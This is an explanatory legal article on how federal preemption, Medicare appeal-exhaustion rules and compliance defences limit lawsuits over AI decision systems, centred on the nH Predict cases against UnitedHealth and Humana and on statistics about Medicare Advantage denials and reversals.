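# How existing sector regulation can shield AI decision systems from liability

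## How federal regulation can block or limit a lawsuit

In the United States, a person injured by a product or service can usually sue for money under state law. Federal agencies regulate many of the industries where these injuries happen, including health insurance, medical devices and aviation. Some of the federal statutes governing these industries bar the lawsuit altogether. Others require the injured person to go through an appeals process before suing, or limit what they can win. Congress passed many of these statutes before anyone used software to approve a nursing stay or read a scan, and judges now apply them to disputes over what such software does.

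An AI decision system is software that makes or heavily influences a decision about a person or a machine, whether it uses machine learning or fixed rules. This definition covers both a neural network that reads X-rays and a program that rejects insurance claims by comparing two billing codes. A broad definition is suitable here because a judge deciding whether federal law displaces a claim compares the duty the plaintiff wants to enforce with the duty the federal rule imposes, and seldom needs to know whether the software learned from data. How the software works matters more at trial, when the plaintiff has to prove that it went wrong and that the error caused the harm.

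Suppose Ruth Keller, 67, is in a nursing facility learning to walk again after breaking a hip. Her health insurer uses a program that compares her with earlier patients and predicts that she will be ready to leave in 16 days. On day 17 the insurer stops paying, against her doctor's advice. Keller cannot afford the daily rate, so she goes home, falls on the stairs and breaks the other hip. Whether she recovers any money in a lawsuit depends on five questions: who must hear the case first, which law applies, what standard of conduct governs, what remedy is available, and whether compliance with the regulator's rules excuses the insurer. She can lose on any of them, usually before anyone has checked whether the prediction was any good.

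### The claim without federal law

Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would take in the circumstances. Keller would have to show that the insurer owed her that care, that it failed to take it (perhaps nobody read her chart before relying on the forecast over her doctor's judgment), and that this failure caused her fall. She might sue the company that wrote the program under product liability law, which can hold a maker liable for defects such as a dangerous design or a missing warning. Courts have disagreed over whether software is a product. Her policy is also a contract. If the insurer promised in it to cover medically necessary nursing care, it may have broken that promise by stopping payment.

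Contract damages would normally give Keller roughly what the policy promised, the price of some more weeks in the facility. Negligence damages also cover the second operation, the pain and the help she now needs at home. They deter carelessness too, because an insurer that expects to pay for falls has a reason to check its forecasts. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract, therefore serves some of the same purposes as regulation. The National Academy of Engineering's *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* (1994) starts from this overlap and asks how the two should fit together.

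### Who must hear the case first

Many federal benefit programmes have their own appeals process, which a claimant usually has to finish before going to court. Lawyers call this requirement exhaustion. For example, a worker who is refused disability benefits by the Social Security Administration must normally ask the agency to reconsider, then go before an administrative judge, then ask the agency's Appeals Council for review before suing. This requirement gives the agency a chance to correct its mistakes and gives the court a record to work from.

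Keller may face this rule if her insurer runs a Medicare Advantage plan, a private health plan that the US government pays to cover people in place of traditional Medicare. If she goes straight to court, the judge may dismiss the suit without reaching the merits. If she appeals and wins, the plan pays for the missing weeks but not for the second hip. An appeal that takes months is also little help to a patient who needs a bed immediately. Courts can sometimes waive the exhaustion requirement, and patients have asked them to do so in the litigation over nH Predict, a program that forecasts nursing stays.

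### Which law applies

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. Supporters of preemption want uniform national rules written by expert agencies, while opponents want states to be free to experiment and to compensate people whom the agencies failed to protect.

Federal preemption can block private lawsuits as well as state legislation, because a jury that makes a company pay for leaving out a warning in effect requires every seller of that product to include it. The Supreme Court has described common-law duties, which judges rather than legislatures develop, as "a potent method of governing conduct and controlling policy". Whether a federal statute preempts these duties depends largely on its wording. *Federal Preemption*, a primer for Congress (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), explains that a ban on state "requirements" normally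 covers common-law duties, whereas the Court read a ban on any state "law or regulation" about boat safety as still allowing injury suits.

In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute that it overrides certain state laws. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed a blood cancer, and a Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because its maker, Monsanto, had put no cancer warning on the label. The federal pesticide statute forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved the label without a cancer warning, and its regulations required Monsanto to use that label until the agency approved or required another. The Court held, seven to two, that the statute preempted Durnell's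 claim.

The justices in *Durnell* disagreed about how specifically to describe the federal duty. Justice Jackson, dissenting with Justice Gorsuch, reasoned that the Missouri duty was the same as the federal one because federal law already bans pesticides whose labels lack necessary warnings. The majority found this description far too general because the EPA had considered cancer in particular and had required no warning. If the federal duty is described broadly, the state duty matches it and the claim is a "parallel claim", which usually survives a clause of this type. Under the majority's narrower description, the state duty is an additional one. Any plaintiff who sues over software that a federal agency has approved can expect the same argument.

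Judges can infer preemption even when a statute has no express preemption clause. They find field preemption when federal regulation leaves states no room to regulate an entire subject. In nuclear safety, for example, a state may not add its own reactor-safety rules, even if they complement the federal ones. Adkins and colleagues note that the Supreme Court does not infer field preemption merely because the federal rules are long and detailed.

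Conflict preemption covers narrower conflicts between federal and state law, such as when a company cannot obey both. If federal law banned avocados with more than 7% oil and a state banned those with less than 8%, nobody could lawfully sell an avocado in that state. The Court has extended this idea of impossibility beyond such direct contradictions. Makers of generic drugs may not change their labels on their own, so federal law preempts claims that they should have added a warning. Brand-name makers can strengthen their labels without prior approval, so patients can often sue them over a missing warning. Two people with the same injury from the same compound can thus have different rights depending on whether they took the generic or brand-name version.

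A state law can also conflict with federal law by obstructing what Congress wanted to achieve. Massachusetts, for instance, could not restrict its agencies' purchases from companies doing business in Burma, because Congress had given the President the job of adjusting sanctions. Justice Thomas rejects this "obstacle" reasoning outright because, he argues, it leads judges to enforce purposes that Congress never enacted. Justice Gorsuch joined him in 2020, but theirs was still a minority view as of May 2023.

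A lawsuit does not conflict with federal law merely because it has a federal connection. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corporation* (2026), a soldier disabled by a suicide bomber at an American base in Afghanistan sued the military contractor that had employed the attacker, and the Supreme Court let the claim proceed. According to the law firm Bracewell (2026), the ruling means that state law does not conflict with federal law when it imposes liability for something the government neither required nor authorised the contractor to do. On the same reasoning, Keller's lawyer would want to know whether any federal rule required or authorised the insurer to rely on the forecast.

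The outcomes of preemption cases are hard to predict. The Supreme Court calls the purpose of Congress the "ultimate touchstone" and sometimes presumes that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety. At other times it decides preemption cases without mentioning that presumption, and since 2016 the federal appeals courts have disagreed over whether it applies to express preemption clauses. Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, reports that academics widely consider the doctrines linking tort law to statutes a muddle, and attributes this to the focus on legislative purpose.

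Congress can also use a saving clause to preserve some state laws or remedies that would otherwise be preempted. Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck veered off course and hit his parked tractor-trailer. He sued the broker that had arranged the shipment, alleging that it had hired a trucking company with a poor federal safety rating. Federal law preempts state laws related to the prices, routes and services of truckers and brokers, but leaves intact "the safety regulatory authority of a State with respect to motor vehicles". The Supreme Court in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026) held unanimously that a duty to choose a trucking company with care concerns motor vehicles, and that the saving clause therefore preserved the claim.

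Whether federal law could block or limit Keller's lawsuit depends largely on who arranged her cover. The Medicare statute has a preemption clause for Medicare Advantage plans. If her employer provided the plan, ERISA applies. This 1974 US federal law governs benefit plans offered by private employers and displaces state laws that "relate to" them. Neither clause would apply to a younger neighbour who bought a policy directly from the same insurer, even if the same program cut off her care.

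### What standard of conduct governs

A federal rule can be a floor, a minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, a maximum that they may not. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states set a higher one. The best-known ceiling comes from *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), a suit over a car without a driver's airbag. The federal regulator had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, partly to hold down costs and let the public get used to airbags. The statute's saving clause for common-law liability defeated express preemption, but the Court still held the claim preempted because a state duty to fit an airbag would have conflicted with the federal rule by removing that choice.

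A federal rule that gives manufacturers a choice does not always block a lawsuit over the option they chose. In *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America*, the regulator had allowed two types of rear seatbelt. The Supreme Court let a claim that Mazda should have installed the safer type go ahead, because the regulator had offered the choice for minor reasons of design and cost. The rule looked much like the one that had blocked a lawsuit in *Geier v. American Honda*, and the justices had to examine why the agency had written each rule to tell them apart.

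Suppose a federal rule requires Keller's insurer to have a doctor review each decision to end care. If the rule is a floor, a state court may find that reasonable care also required calling the facility. If it is a ceiling, state law cannot require more than the review. The answer can also differ between claims in one lawsuit. In a case about a collision at a railway crossing, the Supreme Court held that federal speed limits preempted the claim that the train was going too fast. The claim about inadequate warning devices survived because the federal rules did not cover that subject closely enough. Keller might likewise lose her claim about the insurer's coverage criteria but keep one about a staff member who misread the program's output.

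### What remedy is available

A claim that gets past all of these obstacles can still be worth little, because some federal statutes provide their own remedy and exclude all others. If Keller's coverage comes from her employer, she can generally claim the unpaid benefit but not the cost of the fall that followed.

Judges sometimes take the lack of any other remedy as a sign that Congress did not mean to preempt. *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* concerned an employee contaminated with plutonium. The Supreme Court upheld punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim, although the regulation of nuclear safety is reserved to the federal government. The Court found it "difficult to believe" that Congress would have left victims of nuclear accidents with no recourse to the courts without saying so. Justice Kavanaugh reasoned similarly in a concurrence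 in *Montgomery*. Federal law hardly regulates how brokers choose trucking companies, and he doubted that Congress wanted brokers "to operate in a black hole with no meaningful safety-related regulation".

That black hole would have been an accountability gap, meaning a harm for which the victim has no adequate remedy and no regulator effectively enforces the rule that was broken. *Durnell* is less clear-cut. The dissenters said that the ruling left Durnell without a remedy, and that seems right for him. But the majority could point to a regulator that has re-examined the chemical several times, can demand new data and must answer petitions from the public. The value of that oversight depends on how well the agency does its job, which the case did not test.

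### Whether compliance excuses the defendant

Finally, if the insurer followed every federal rule, it can raise the compliance defence, the argument that a defendant who met the regulator's requirements should not be liable. At common law, this defence usually helps the defendant but does not settle the case. Jurors may treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care and still decide that reasonable care required more, since most safety rules set minimums. This approach goes back at least to *Grand Trunk Railway Co. v. Ives*, an 1892 Supreme Court case about a death at a railway crossing. Adkins and colleagues report that some courts go further and hold that a product which meets government regulations is not defective as a matter of law.

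Breaking a rule affects liability more than following one does. Under the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), an influential summary of the common law, a person who violates a statute without excuse is negligent if the statute was meant to prevent the type of accident that occurred and to protect the class of people that includes the victim. Reasonable efforts to comply count as an excuse. If Keller's insurer skipped a review that a statute required, she would cite this doctrine, called negligence per se. The insurer would reply that the statute is meant to get medical bills paid, not to prevent falls on stairs, and that argument has some force.

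Legislatures can change the default in either direction. Congress has provided that a company can still be sued at common law even if it complies with federal consumer product safety rules. Congress can also create a regulatory safe harbour, which protects a party from liability if it meets stated conditions. For example, under federal copyright law, a website does not owe damages for infringing uploads if it removes them promptly when notified and meets certain other conditions.

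Preemption can protect a defendant from liability even without a safe harbour. The insurance publisher IRMI observes that *Durnell* treats the approved label as more than evidence of compliance. The majority specified that Monsanto was relying on the EPA's specific finding that the label needed no cancer warning, not merely on the EPA's registration of the product. A company that has only passed a general inspection has a weaker argument than one whose regulator examined the disputed feature and required the company to keep it unchanged.

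### What an early ruling means

Defendants often raise these points in a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case based on the complaint alone. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they could support a legal claim. Under the Supreme Court's *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the facts must make the claim plausible, which takes more than a "sheer possibility" of wrongdoing but does not require that wrongdoing be probable. *The Supreme Court — Leading Cases* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2009) objected that the decision had in effect imposed the probability test it disclaimed.

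A ruling on such a motion does not decide whether the program was inaccurate or whether the insurer relied on it. If Keller's complaint survives, she can demand documents, question witnesses and try to prove both. If she loses on preemption, the insurer's records of how the program performed may never be disclosed. Several of the leading cases on AI decision systems have reached only this stage.

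Montgomery is in a similar position. The Supreme Court sent his case back, but he still has to prove that the broker chose carelessly, and Justice Kavanaugh expects brokers who acted reasonably to win such suits. Durnell, by contrast, had already persuaded a jury. He sued in 2019, won an award after a nine-day trial, and lost it on preemption grounds in June 2026.

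## The nH Predict lawsuits and the duty to exhaust Medicare appeals

Ruth Keller is invented, but the program that ended her nursing care resembles nH Predict, which estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The company behind it, naviHealth, manages that care for several Medicare Advantage insurers and has belonged to UnitedHealth Group since 2020. In 2023, patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota and Humana in Kentucky over the program. None had finished the Medicare appeals process, so each judge first had to decide whether the court could hear the case. Both let the patients continue, for partly different reasons. Neither judge decided whether the program was inaccurate or how the insurers used it.

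### What the program does and how the insurers allegedly used it

After a stroke or a broken hip, many patients spend weeks in a nursing facility or rehabilitation hospital before going home. Insurers call this post-acute care. nH Predict compares a new patient's diagnoses, age, living situation and physical function with those of earlier patients, and estimates how much of this care the patient will need. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes one such forecast for a patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019. A naviHealth document projected 16.6 days of care based on "similar patients". According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth issued a denial on the 17th day.

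A forecast like this can help a hospital plan a discharge even if many patients need more or less time than predicted. It becomes a problem if an insurer treats the average as a limit. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, told insurers that AI could "assist" in predicting a length of stay, but that they had to base medical necessity decisions on the individual patient's circumstances.

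The patients allege that the insurers did treat it as a limit. In *The Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, they claim that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians, overrode their treating doctors' recommendations, and threatened to fire employees who departed from its "rigid criteria". The patients in *The Estate of Joanne Barrows v. Humana, Inc* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky, make similar claims. They also allege that Humana's staff refuse to show patients their nH Predict reports, which leaves them unable to find out why the payments stopped.

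UnitedHealth's side says that nH Predict is a tool for supporting care and that physicians make the coverage decisions. In the Minnesota case, according to the court, it denies "any use of nH Predict". Unless that denial concerns only coverage decisions, it is hard to reconcile with the company's own documents. The Senate subcommittee obtained a January 2022 presentation in which a naviHealth coordinator completes nH Predict while the patient is still in hospital, "to determine optimal" placement afterwards. UnitedHealthcare replied that the document was wrong to the extent it suggested that the algorithm decided who could enter a facility.

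Humana has used naviHealth as a contractor since 2017, but the subcommittee could not establish how far Humana used predictive technology to deny requests. Both companies told the subcommittee that only physicians issue final denials on medical grounds. Even if this is true, the patients may still have a case, because a physician under pressure to agree with a forecast can sign a denial without much thought. The subcommittee raised this possibility, citing press reports that UnitedHealthcare set its reviewers performance goals tied to the algorithm's recommendations. Only the companies' internal records could show how often reviewers departed from the forecast.

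### The appeals process and the statute behind it

A Medicare Advantage patient can enter the appeals process in two ways. If the plan refuses to approve care in advance, the patient asks it to reconsider, and if it refuses again, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer hired by CMS. If the plan is ending care that has already begun, as Keller's did, the patient appeals to a Quality Improvement Organization, another independent reviewer, and can ask it to reconsider its decision. Either patient can then appeal to an administrative law judge and then to the Medicare Appeals Council. They can normally sue only after the Council has ruled. The process is described as having four or five levels, depending on whether the court is included.

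Congress borrowed this rule from the Social Security Act. Under 42 U.S.C. 405(g), a claimant can sue after a "final decision" by the Secretary, who for Medicare is the Secretary of Health and Human Services. Section 405(h) bars other routes to court. In the leading case, *Heckler v. Ringer* (1984), four patients wanted Medicare to pay for an operation intended to relieve breathing problems, which the Secretary had refused to cover. The patients said they were challenging the Secretary's policy and procedures, but the Supreme Court held that they were essentially seeking payment for the surgery. A claim falls under section 405 if its legal basis is the Medicare Act, or if it is "inextricably intertwined" with a claim for benefits. A patient contesting a denial therefore cannot avoid section 405 by suing under a different law.

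Freeman Ringer himself had not had the operation because he could not afford it. The Court held that he had to have it before he could ask Medicare to pay. This part of the ruling reflects a distinction within the exhaustion requirement. Courts cannot waive presentment, the step of submitting a claim for benefits, but they can waive the remaining steps.

The Supreme Court developed the grounds for waiver in two Social Security cases. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits, and he argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing first. The Court let him sue without finishing his appeals because this question was separate from whether he was disabled, and because a later payment could not fully repair the harm of going without benefits in the meantime. He then lost on the merits. *Bowen v. City of New York* (1986) is closer to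 the nH Predict cases. The Social Security Administration had secretly presumed that many people with mental illness were able to work, instead of assessing each of them properly. The Court excused them from finishing their appeals, partly because going through the process could trigger "a severe medical setback".

Lower courts took three factors from these cases: whether the claim is collateral to the claim for benefits, whether waiting would cause irreparable harm, and whether further appeals would be futile. The Supreme Court warned in *Bowen* against applying them mechanically, and courts still disagree about whether a claimant needs all three.

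### How the Minnesota court applied the rule

The patients in Minnesota argued that they were challenging how UnitedHealth made its decisions, not the decisions themselves. The court rejected this distinction in February 2025. The patients had sued because the insurer refused to pay for their care, so all seven of their claims were intertwined with benefits, even though each relied on state law. They had met the presentment requirement by asking for coverage, but none had obtained a final decision from the Appeals Council, so the lawsuit could proceed only if the exhaustion requirement was waived.

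The first factor went against the patients because the court had already found their claims intertwined with benefits, and it thought it hard to conceive how they could also be "wholly collateral" to benefits. The patients did better on irreparable harm. An insurer decides whether to cover post-acute care before or during the treatment, so a patient who loses coverage has to pay or go without while the appeal is pending. The complaint described patients who went without and then got worse or died. The same court had found no irreparable harm in an earlier case, where the claimant's benefits had continued during the appeal.

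The court also found the appeals futile, based on two allegations against UnitedHealth. The company allegedly issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, so the patient had to start again. It also allegedly paid the few claims that reached the late stages, which ended those appeals before the Council could issue a decision that a court could review. If both allegations are true, a patient can win repeatedly without ever becoming entitled to sue.

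This ruling is vulnerable on the first factor, because the Minnesota court found that the patients' claims are not collateral. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region that includes Minnesota, has listed the three factors with "and" in one case and "or" in another, and has not settled which is right. If it ever requires all three, the patients will lose the waiver.

### How the Kentucky court applied it

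Six months later, the Kentucky court interpreted most of a similar complaint differently. It considered what the patients would have to prove for each claim. For breach of contract, they would have to prove that Humana had promised an individual assessment by medical professionals and had used nH Predict instead, but not that any particular denial was wrong. The court read this claim as seeking a refund of premiums, on the theory that customers had paid for a better service than they received. The proposed class included people who had bought a Humana plan and never made a claim for benefits.

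On this reading, the patients could pursue most of the remaining claims, including those for unjust enrichment and fraud, without first exhausting their Medicare appeals. They had already conceded that federal law preempted three others. The exception was an unfair competition claim under North Carolina law, alleging that the program led Humana to cut off care too early. To prove that, the patients would have to show that Humana should have kept paying, so the claim was tied to benefits.

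Under this distinction, someone like Keller could sue at once over the premiums she paid for an assessment she never got. But the court made clear that patients who want damages for a wrong benefits decision must first exhaust their appeals, and a claim over her second broken hip would fall into that category. Without a waiver, she could immediately bring only the premium claim, the least valuable part of her case.

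The court waived the exhaustion requirement for all the claims to the extent that it applied to them. Its clearest example of futility was Sharon Merkley's case. According to the complaint, Humana denied her the same care seven times within 30 days, each time after she had won an appeal and without any factual basis. She returned to the hospital a month later, and Humana allegedly denied her post-acute care five more times in the same way. The complaint also alleges that Humana pays most of the claims that reach an administrative law judge.

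This waiver may be more vulnerable on appeal than the one in Minnesota. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, holds that the Supreme Court has "sharply limited" the exception in *Bowen*. A claimant there can avoid section 405(h) only if applying it would mean "no review at all". The Kentucky court quoted this test but then applied only the three ordinary factors. It also found the patients' claims collateral because they concerned procedure, even though the only claim it had clearly held subject to exhaustion was the one it had just described as intertwined with benefits.

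The patients can still argue that they meet the stricter test. If Humana issues a new denial after every successful appeal and pays any patient who nears the end of the appeals process, no patient will obtain the final decision that section 405(g) requires, and no court will review the practice. This argument depends on proving that Humana uses the alleged tactics, and uses them consistently enough to keep every patient out of court.

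### The insurers' case for exhaustion

The insurers have a serious argument. Congress chose to send disputes over Medicare benefits through an agency, and patients can recast almost any denial as a complaint about the process that led to it. If that were enough to get into court, few patients with a lawyer would need to appeal, and the agency would seldom apply its expertise. In *Shalala v. Illinois Council on Long Term Care* (2000), the source of the "no review at all" test, the Supreme Court accepted that requiring claims to go through the agency first would sometimes cause hardship through delay.

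Humana also argued that CMS already forbids plans to mislead their members and can punish those that do. The Kentucky court answered that, on the facts alleged, CMS would never review Humana's conduct because no patient would complete the appeals process. This answer seems incomplete, because CMS can audit a plan without waiting for a patient to appeal, and the Senate subcommittee reported that CMS does so every year. But the subcommittee found that these audits had failed to curb the problems it documented, and that CMS was not collecting the figures by type of service that would have revealed them.

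Both insurers argued that the patients should have sued the Secretary, but both courts ruled that private companies running Medicare Advantage plans can be defendants too. The Minnesota court rejected UnitedHealth's argument that courts can waive exhaustion only for constitutional claims, saying it misread precedent. Humana argued late in the case that presentment meant presenting a claim to the Secretary. The Kentucky court held that a patient presents a claim by asking the insurer for coverage, since the insurer makes the first decision on the government's behalf.

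The insurers could add that the appeals process works for the people who use it. By her own account, Merkley kept winning her appeals. A plan that pays a claim before the hearing gives the patient the benefit she asked for, and courts normally encourage parties to settle. But a late payment may not repair the harm, as the Supreme Court recognised in *Eldridge* and *Bowen*. Paying before the hearing also leaves the insurer's use of the program unexamined, so the next patient may receive the same kind of denial.

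Both waivers rest on allegations that the insurers have not yet had to answer with evidence. Because exhaustion concerns the court's power to hear the case, a defendant can challenge that power again by disputing the facts. If the records showed that repeat denials were rare, or that each followed a real change in the patient's condition, the finding of futility would be in doubt. For now, the Minnesota case continues on two contract-based claims that also survived preemption, and the court issued a discovery order in 2026.

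### What the reversal figures measure

Both complaints allege that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal, and commentators often quote this as a "90% error rate" for nH Predict. The patients in Minnesota use the figure to argue that UnitedHealth must have known the program was inaccurate. The figure is reasonable evidence that the company had cause to check the program's accuracy, but it does not show how often the program was wrong.

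Take 1,000 denials that follow the averages for all Medicare Advantage plans in 2024. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), a count by a health policy research organisation, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those. (Prior authorisation means getting the insurer's approval before treatment.) The 1,000 denials then divide as follows:

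| Outcome | Denials |
|---|---|
| Appealed and reversed | 93 |
| Appealed and upheld | 22 |
| Never appealed | 885 |

If every reversal corrected a mistake and every denial upheld on appeal was right, the insurers' error rate depends on the 885 denials that patients did not appeal. If all 885 were correct, the insurers were wrong in 93 of 1,000 cases, or about 9%. If all 885 were mistaken, they were wrong in 978, or about 98%. The reversal rate cannot narrow this range, because patients who appeal may differ from those who do not. Some patients probably don't appeal because they expect to lose. Others are too ill, don't know that they can appeal, or pay for the care themselves.

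The assumption is also doubtful. KFF points out that an insurer may reverse a denial because it later received documents missing from the doctor's first request. In *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), KFF adds a strategic reason. If the plan upholds its own denial, the case goes to the independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's star rating, a quality score that Medicare publishes. Because so few patients appeal, a plan may prefer to reverse the denials of those who do.

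Even a reliable error rate for denials would not measure the program's accuracy. The 1,000 denials in the example come from about 13,000 requests, most of which the insurers approved, and the figures do not show which cases involved a predictive program. nH Predict also estimates the care a patient will need, while an appeal produces a yes or no. Measuring the program's accuracy would require comparing its forecasts with the care that patients turned out to need, including patients whose coverage was not cut. Neither court had such a comparison.

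An audit of a sample of denials gives a better idea of how often insurers are wrong, because it includes patients who never appealed. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services audited a sample from 2019 and found, as the Senate subcommittee reported, that 13% of the denied requests for prior authorisation met Medicare's rules. The audit covered all kinds of care and did not assess nH Predict in particular. The 13% rate is far below the reversal rate on appeal, and it amounts to about 85,000 wrongly refused requests in a year.

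The figures closest to nH Predict come from HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). In June 2024, 19 insurers refused 12% of requests to admit patients to nursing facilities. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals and won 95% of those appeals. naviHealth handled half of the requests and refused 14% of them, compared with 11% for requests that insurers handled themselves. When patients appealed naviHealth's refusals, insurers reversed 97% of them. In *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, Becker's reports that UnitedHealth's reversal rate was 99.7%.

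A reversal rate that high is difficult to explain by missing paperwork alone, and the inspector general concluded that some patients had initially been refused care they needed. But these requests concerned admission to a facility, whereas the lawsuits mainly challenge decisions about how long to keep paying. Reversal rates also varied by type of care. In *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, HHS OIG found that insurers reversed only 43% of appealed refusals for rehabilitation hospitals and 36% for long-term hospitals, although they refused such requests far more often. Treating reversal rates as error rates would therefore imply that insurers' refusals are least accurate for the type of care they rarely refuse by comparison.

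*Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives KFF's latest figures. In 2025, the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers, with 69% of enrolment, denied 12% of standard prior authorization requests and reversed 67% of the denials that patients appealed. These figures do not show that denials rose and reversals fell after 2024, because they cover only those six insurers and leave out urgent requests. Insurers did not have to publish how many denials patients appealed, so nobody can repeat the calculation above for 2025.

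Denial rates can also mislead, because insurers differ in how often they require approval. In 2024 UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Humana 5.8%, but Humana had 2.2 requests per member, compared with 1.0 at UnitedHealth. Multiplying the two figures gives about 13 denials per 100 members at each company.

### The Senate subcommittee's figures

An insurer's overall denial rate can hide a sharp change in one kind of care. From 2019 to 2022, UnitedHealthcare's overall rate barely moved, from 7.3% to 7.6%, while its rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7% to 22.7%. The Senate subcommittee obtained the breakdown from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers:

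| Share of requests denied, 2019 and 2022 | Nursing facility | Rehabilitation hospital | Long-term hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% to 12.6% | 43.6% to 71.4% | 53.7% to 83.7% |
| Humana | 7.1% to 6.3% | 55.4% to 51.3% | 57.3% to 61.4% |
| CVS | 18.8% to 19.7% | 39.3% to 48.1% | 61.7% to 72.5% |

UnitedHealthcare's denials of requests for nursing facility care rose ninefold, most steeply after naviHealth began managing its post-acute care in 2021. The timing supports the patients' suspicions, but other figures in the table make the link to naviHealth less clear. Humana also used naviHealth, and its denial rate for nursing facilities fell slightly. CVS denied a larger share of these requests than UnitedHealthcare in every year. UnitedHealthcare's rate had also begun to rise in 2020, before naviHealth took over. The subcommittee's majority staff, who wrote the report, considered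 the pattern troubling whether software or people had produced it.

Internal documents show that when UnitedHealthcare tested a different program, meant to approve requests automatically, a committee learned that reviews had become faster and denials had increased. According to the minutes, denials rose because of evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. In December 2022, staff discussed using machine learning to identify the denials that patients were likely to appeal. The company described this as a way to make the correct decision earlier. The subcommittee suspected that extra care would go to the denials most likely to be appealed, rather than to wrong denials in general. If so, reversal rates could fall without the remaining denials becoming more accurate.

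### WISeR and traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorisation, but on 1 January 2026 CMS began a trial of it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Private technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as nerve stimulators, steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for chronic wounds.

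The companies have a financial interest in the outcome because CMS calculates their pay from "requests that did not result in a paid claim", as Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. CMS requires a clinician to review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. This penalty only works if patients appeal. According to KFF, patients in traditional Medicare's older prior authorisation programmes appealed 6.4% of denials in 2022 and won 28.7% of those appeals. At the same rates, a company would lose its payment for about 18 of every 1,000 denials.

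Section 405 applies to WISeR as it does to Medicare Advantage. *Ringer* was a case about traditional Medicare, and the upper levels of appeal are the same in both programmes. A WISeR patient may find it harder to get into court than Keller would. If she cannot afford the procedure without Medicare's approval, she may never have it, and the government's lawyers would compare her to Freeman Ringer, who had no claim to present. A court would have to decide whether a rejected request for prior authorisation counts as a claim. The Kentucky court's reasoning about contracts would probably not help her, because she bought no insurance policy from the company that reviewed her request.

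*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reported that doctors and patients found the early trial "horrendous" and full of red tape, while federal officials defended prior authorisation as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS for documents and obtained about 1,000 pages. Writing for the group, Cohen (2026) said in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that the pages revealed widespread delays and denials and included reports of harm to patients. A later release contained letters that CMS had sent between January and March. Hanson reports that in these letters the agency challenged four of the six companies over backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. The regulator was thus questioning denials within weeks, without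 waiting for any patient to exhaust an appeal.

Senate Democrats tried to end the trial in July 2026 but lost on a party-line vote (Olsen 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). The trial was still running in November, and by then there was some evidence that it was reducing use of the targeted services. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz 2026) summarises a *JAMA* study that compared the six states with others over the first six months. Steroid injections fell by about 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%, with no significant change in services outside the trial. The study counted procedures and did not measure how many of the patients who went without one needed it.

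## The nH Predict lawsuits and Medicare preemption

After excusing the patients from finishing their Medicare appeals, both judges considered UnitedHealth and Humana's argument that the Medicare statute displaces every state-law claim about how a Medicare Advantage plan decides what to cover. The Minnesota judge dismissed five of seven claims on this ground. In Kentucky, four of eight claims survived. The claims that survived in both courts accuse the insurer of breaking its written promise about who would make the decisions. On this reasoning, Keller could sue her insurer for letting a program end her nursing care after promising that clinicians would decide, but not for being wrong to end it.

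### The preemption clause and the 2003 amendment

Part C of the Medicare statute governs Medicare Advantage. Under its preemption clause, 42 U.S.C. 1395w-26(b)(3), the federal standards for these plans "shall supersede any State law or regulation" with respect to them, except state licensing and solvency laws. Courts agree that a "standard" means a provision of the statute or a regulation published in the Code of Federal Regulations. A letter from CMS to insurers is not a standard, although it can show how the agency interprets a regulation.

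Before December 2003, the clause generally displaced a state law only if it was inconsistent with a federal standard, although federal standards always prevailed on a few listed subjects, including coverage decisions. Congress then removed the inconsistency requirement. If state and federal law both require insurers to keep medical records confidential, for example, an insurer can obey both. The old requirement would have protected that state law, but the present clause can displace it. The *Durnell* dissenters' argument that a state duty survives if it matches the federal one is therefore of little help to patients.

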